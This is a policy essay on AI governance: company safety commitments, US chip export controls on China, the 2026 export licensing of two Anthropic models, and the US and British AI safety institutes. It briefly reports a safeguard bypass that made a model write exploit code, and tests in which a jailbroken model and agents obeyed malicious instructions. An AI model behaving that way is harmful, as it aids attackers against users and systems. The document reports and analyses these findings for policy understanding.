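Embedded evaluators resemble the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, but they don't have the state's power behind them. Anthropic has started working with its evaluators, and Amodei noted that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. The evaluators can embarrass a company that breaks its promises, but if the company openly changes a promise first, as Anthropic did in February, they will have no broken promise to report.

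Statutes are harder for a company to rewrite than its own policies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company can still amend its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much from its newest model versions about every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a company could easily choose to break the law and pay the fine.

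The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Three percent of the $33.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, roughly what its newest models brought in each week.

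## The Commerce Department, its export controls and its safety institute

The US Commerce Department can forbid a sale outright, whereas a company that is fined can pay and carry on. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of AI chips to China. Another part of the department runs a small institute that tests AI models but has no power over the companies that make them. Officials argued that both the chip controls and the institute would make the country safer and help it stay ahead.

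### How the chip controls work

A company that wants to export a controlled chip to a restricted country must ask BIS for a licence. The bureau announces in advance how it will treat applications. A "presumption of denial" means it will refuse almost all of them, while case-by-case review gives the exporter a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled products.

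Chips are easier to control than software. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes those. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

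| Chip or limit | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20, which Nvidia designed for China | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Limit for case-by-case review since January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| B200, a newer Nvidia chip | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H200 but fetches data from memory almost as quickly. Training a model depends mostly on calculation speed, while generating answers with a finished model depends heavily on memory speed. The H20 is therefore poor for training models but fairly good for running them.

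Supporters of the controls argue that China's armed forces would otherwise use American chips to design weapons and process intelligence. That argument holds whether or not anyone in the United States slows down. Some supporters add that a lead over China gives American developers time for safety work, but that benefit depends on developers using the time that way. In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies with a clear lead might "spend" part of it on learning to understand their models before building much more powerful ones.

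### Four years of reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It said China was using them to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that officials first worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general and only later focused on China.

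BIS put security ahead of sales in 2022 when it limited exports of powerful chips to China, but Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell just below the limits. BIS tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new ones. BIS also began to require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the rules by building a data centre abroad.

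In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department's "diffusion rule" extended the licence requirement to most of the world. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while most other countries faced limits on quantity. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). It linked sales to safety more directly than any other chip rule. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations".

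Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing it. The older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies remained in force, but some exporters may have assumed otherwise, because BIS (2026) issued guidance a year later telling them to keep applying for those licences. Data centres that had already received chips covered by this requirement without a licence could go on using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced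 computing* (2026).

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that exporting its H20 chip to China required a licence, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer. The requirement cost Nvidia about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, and linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

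In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The payment did nothing to reduce any risk the chip posed to national security. It also raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute bars BIS from charging for licence applications.

After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. This time the government would collect a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Routing the chips through the United States presumably helped to avoid the ban on export taxes.

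The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 policy into effect in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that exports not delay any American customer's order and that an independent American laboratory test a sample of each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia may send China at most one H200 for every two it ships to customers in the United States.

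The Bureau of Industry and Security called the change "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The conditions were meant to ensure, among other things, that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States, a far more modest aim than Sullivan's. Officials again favored sales, though the conditions limited them, and the reason they gave was American leadership, which Sullivan had cited as a reason for withholding chips.

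### The position in December 2026

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and similar chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. If the government collected the tariff on the full price, it raised $600 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping the sales and did not say whether they would resume. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

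The Chinese government had probably done more than the American one to keep H200s out of China. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

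On 16 November BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting time in data centres abroad to train models on chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS said it wanted to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*, 2026). Exporters and data centres must now check who owns their customers, and most advanced chips need a licence before they go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Lutnick had decided that chips sold to these five countries were unusually likely to end up elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

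The Commerce Department chose security, but the timing of its rule suggests that politics mattered as much as any new assessment of the danger. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier, after reports of an affair with the head of a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the "long-awaited" rule the latest sign of the affair's influence on policy. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad for years before the scandal.

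### Nvidia's argument and the reply

Huang had long argued that selling to China was better for American security. Developers write much of their AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to other hardware takes time and money. Nvidia argues that if it leaves China, Chinese developers will write for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei will use the revenue to improve them, and other countries may eventually buy the Chinese system. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

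His critics reply that China gets the computing power immediately, while any American influence over its developers is uncertain. They add that Beijing will develop its own chips whatever Nvidia does, and will use American ones only until it can replace them. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official who leads Anthropic's work on national security, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly (Chhabra, 2025).

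Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support the critics' prediction, because the Chinese government turned away chips that its companies wanted. The restrictions also suggest that Huang was right to think dependence matters, since Beijing was evidently willing to accept that loss to avoid it. The American controls may have strengthened Beijing's resolve to avoid dependence, though Chinese leaders were promoting a domestic chip industry well before 2022.

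Another weakness of dependence as a security policy is that it gives Washington power over Beijing only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, which Nvidia opposed. A seller that depends on its customer's money may also become reluctant to threaten a cutoff.

Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Nvidia wants customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and is short of chips. But Anthropic has also given up some business for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra told the senators that no other frontier company had done so.

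### How much time a lead can buy

If the United States slows its AI development while China continues at full speed, the extra time it gains for safety work by the time China catches up equals its original lead, however much it slows. If it starts L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of full speed, its lead shrinks by 1 − f months every month and lasts L/(1 − f) months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year, during which the United States makes six months' worth of progress and so gains six months for safety work. It would gain the same amount by stopping completely for six months.

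Export controls can improve on this if they slow China down too. If China moves at a fraction r of full speed, the lead lasts L/(r − f) months and the extra time for safety is

(1 − f) × L/(r − f)

The following table uses a lead of six months and invented speeds.

| American speed | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
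| 50% | 80% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 70% | 80% | 60 months | 18 months |
| 80% | 80% | Indefinitely | 2.4 months each year |

A lasting handicap for the rival can therefore be worth more than the initial lead, because the leader can slow to the rival's speed without ever falling behind. This calculation assumes that each country's speed is independent of the other's. If Chinese companies progress partly by copying American models, an American slowdown will also slow them, and the lead will last longer.

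Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that computing power gives the United States a lasting advantage over China. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI, and argues that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the research itself, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. Parrack therefore thinks that pacing might slow the United States only a little overall, or not at all.

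He considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its computing power in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls might break down during the slowdown. To illustrate the second with invented totals, suppose the United States has the equivalent of 18 million H200s and China has 2 million, which is Parrack's ratio of nine to one. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong crossed the border, the ratio would fall to about seven to one, and a few shipments of that size would remove much of the American advantage.

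The estimated US lead in the models themselves is much shorter. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). Controls on chips do not prevent distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said, also in July, that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

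Amodei thinks AI's risks can become "very small" with the right choices, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the American lead is far too short for the years of slowdown this would take. They also hope the pause they recommend would convince China that the United States is serious.

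Much of the disagreement is about how long safety work will take. If one more year would be enough, a six-month lead and effective controls could provide it in the table's third case. If the work needs five more years, none of the cases helps much. Even with both countries at 80 percent of full speed, it would take 25 years to gain the extra five.

Controls might also make the negotiations harder. In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Still, the two governments agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents while many of the controls were in force, so the controls did not prevent all cooperation.

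In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether the lead is worth so much. He accepts that democracies need enough power to defend themselves, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models may not bring military dominance over a country with more factories and engineers. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it.

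### Whether anybody has spent the lead

No American government is known to have taken advantage of a lead over China to slow AI development. Officials have more often cited the race as a reason to hurry, as Hegseth did when he told the Pentagon that "speed wins". Among the companies' decisions, Anthropic's six-week training delay comes closest, but Amodei explained it by the need for better security and alignment. Anthropic's safety framework promises delays in some cases where the company has a significant lead, but that means a lead over all its competitors, the closest of which are American.

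The chip decisions also show that officials were willing to give up some of the American lead for other goals. In 2025 they allowed H20 sales as part of a trade deal, and a year later they were allowing sales of much better chips and taking a share of the price. Each sale may have reduced the time that American developers could later use for safety, without making any model safer.

One could argue that nobody has needed to use the lead yet. Until recently, most developers did not think their models were dangerous enough to justify a long slowdown, and a lead preserved in 2022 could still be useful in 2027. But Amodei also argues against a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. As long as a rival is only months behind, people can make the same argument against any proposal to use the lead for a slowdown.

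### The controls on Claude

In June 2026 the Commerce Department held back an American model on safety grounds for the first time, using a law written for exports. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. This applied to foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. The letter restricted access to the models, not chips, and treated using them over the internet as an export even though they stayed on American computers.

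Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this on to officials. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from criminals, who could use other models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could check it.

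The order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied on one power over emerging technologies essential to national security and another over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But BIS had stated in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department's rules that month required Anthropic to get a licence before answering a question from a Canadian, while Nvidia could apply to sell H200s to a company in Beijing and have the application reviewed case by case.

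On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. American leadership had now been given as a reason for denying chips to China, for selling them, and for putting a model back on the market.

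In this case, security took priority for 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before the order. So an administration known to dislike AI regulation forced a company with a reputation for caution to stop selling the model. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, since officials lifted the controls quickly, but the government could hardly have known that on the first day because it had no agreed standard for judging such a flaw.

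Just Security noted that some observers wondered whether officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His description would also fit the department's decisions on exports of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips.

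### The institute that lost the word "safety"

The department already had experts who could have judged the flaw. It had set up the AI Safety Institute after Biden signed an executive order in October 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and a company that disliked the results could release its model anyway.

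Gina Raimondo made her case for this work in November 2024, at the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, held in San Francisco. She said that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to more innovation, so that the process reinforces itself. She also warned against advancing as quickly as possible without thinking about the consequences.

An official tester fits Raimondo's argument well because it has no model to sell. But the institute tested mainly for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks, and most buyers gain little from knowing that a model won't help someone else make a pathogen. Her argument therefore applied better to tests of reliability and privacy than to much of the institute's work.

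In October 2024, more than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by law. Congress had not done so when Biden left office. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025. The next month, the department's standards agency removed mentions of "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the terms under which outside researchers worked with the institute.

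In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The center was to be the industry's main contact in government, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

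Lutnick nevertheless kept much of the old work. CAISI would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and look for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The market offers little reward for these tests because the harms fall mostly on people other than the customer, but Lutnick kept them on security grounds. Under its new remit, CAISI had less scope to address harms that don't threaten national security, such as unfair treatment of job applicants.

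In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Software agents based on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

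This was a new form of Raimondo's argument, with safety as a reason to buy American. The differences were large enough to be useful to any buyer, but an agency whose job includes promoting American AI has a motive to publish results that make American models look good. Its tests would be more convincing if it reported the faults of American models just as prominently.

CAISI's part in the Fable 5 dispute is better evidence on whether safety work builds trust. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, and the controls ended soon afterwards. The tests seem to have helped get the product back on sale despite the government's distrust. Anthropic then promised designated government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help them. Another developer had already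 limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown.

These companies had good reason to cooperate because they had seen Lutnick shut down a competitor's best product with a letter. The institute's tests may therefore have gained influence more because another office in the same department could stop a sale than because customers had begun to reward safety.

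### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He justified the change partly by saying it would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", since people had to trust AI before the country could benefit from it.

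The British institute changed less than the American one. Kyle said its work would stay the same, and he gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse. It also kept a large research programme on whether people can keep control of advanced AI. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million international fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon among the partners.

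Money is part of the explanation. The British government put £100 million into the team that became the institute, whereas Congress gave the American one $10 million in 2024. Politics also helped, because Kyle belonged to the same government before and after the change and did not want to disown the institute's earlier work. Britain may also have had more to gain from testing. It has few companies that could build the best models, but it can influence all of those models by becoming good at finding their faults.

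Neither institute can stop a model's release. The British institute depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised a law on the most powerful models, but the government has yet to pass it.
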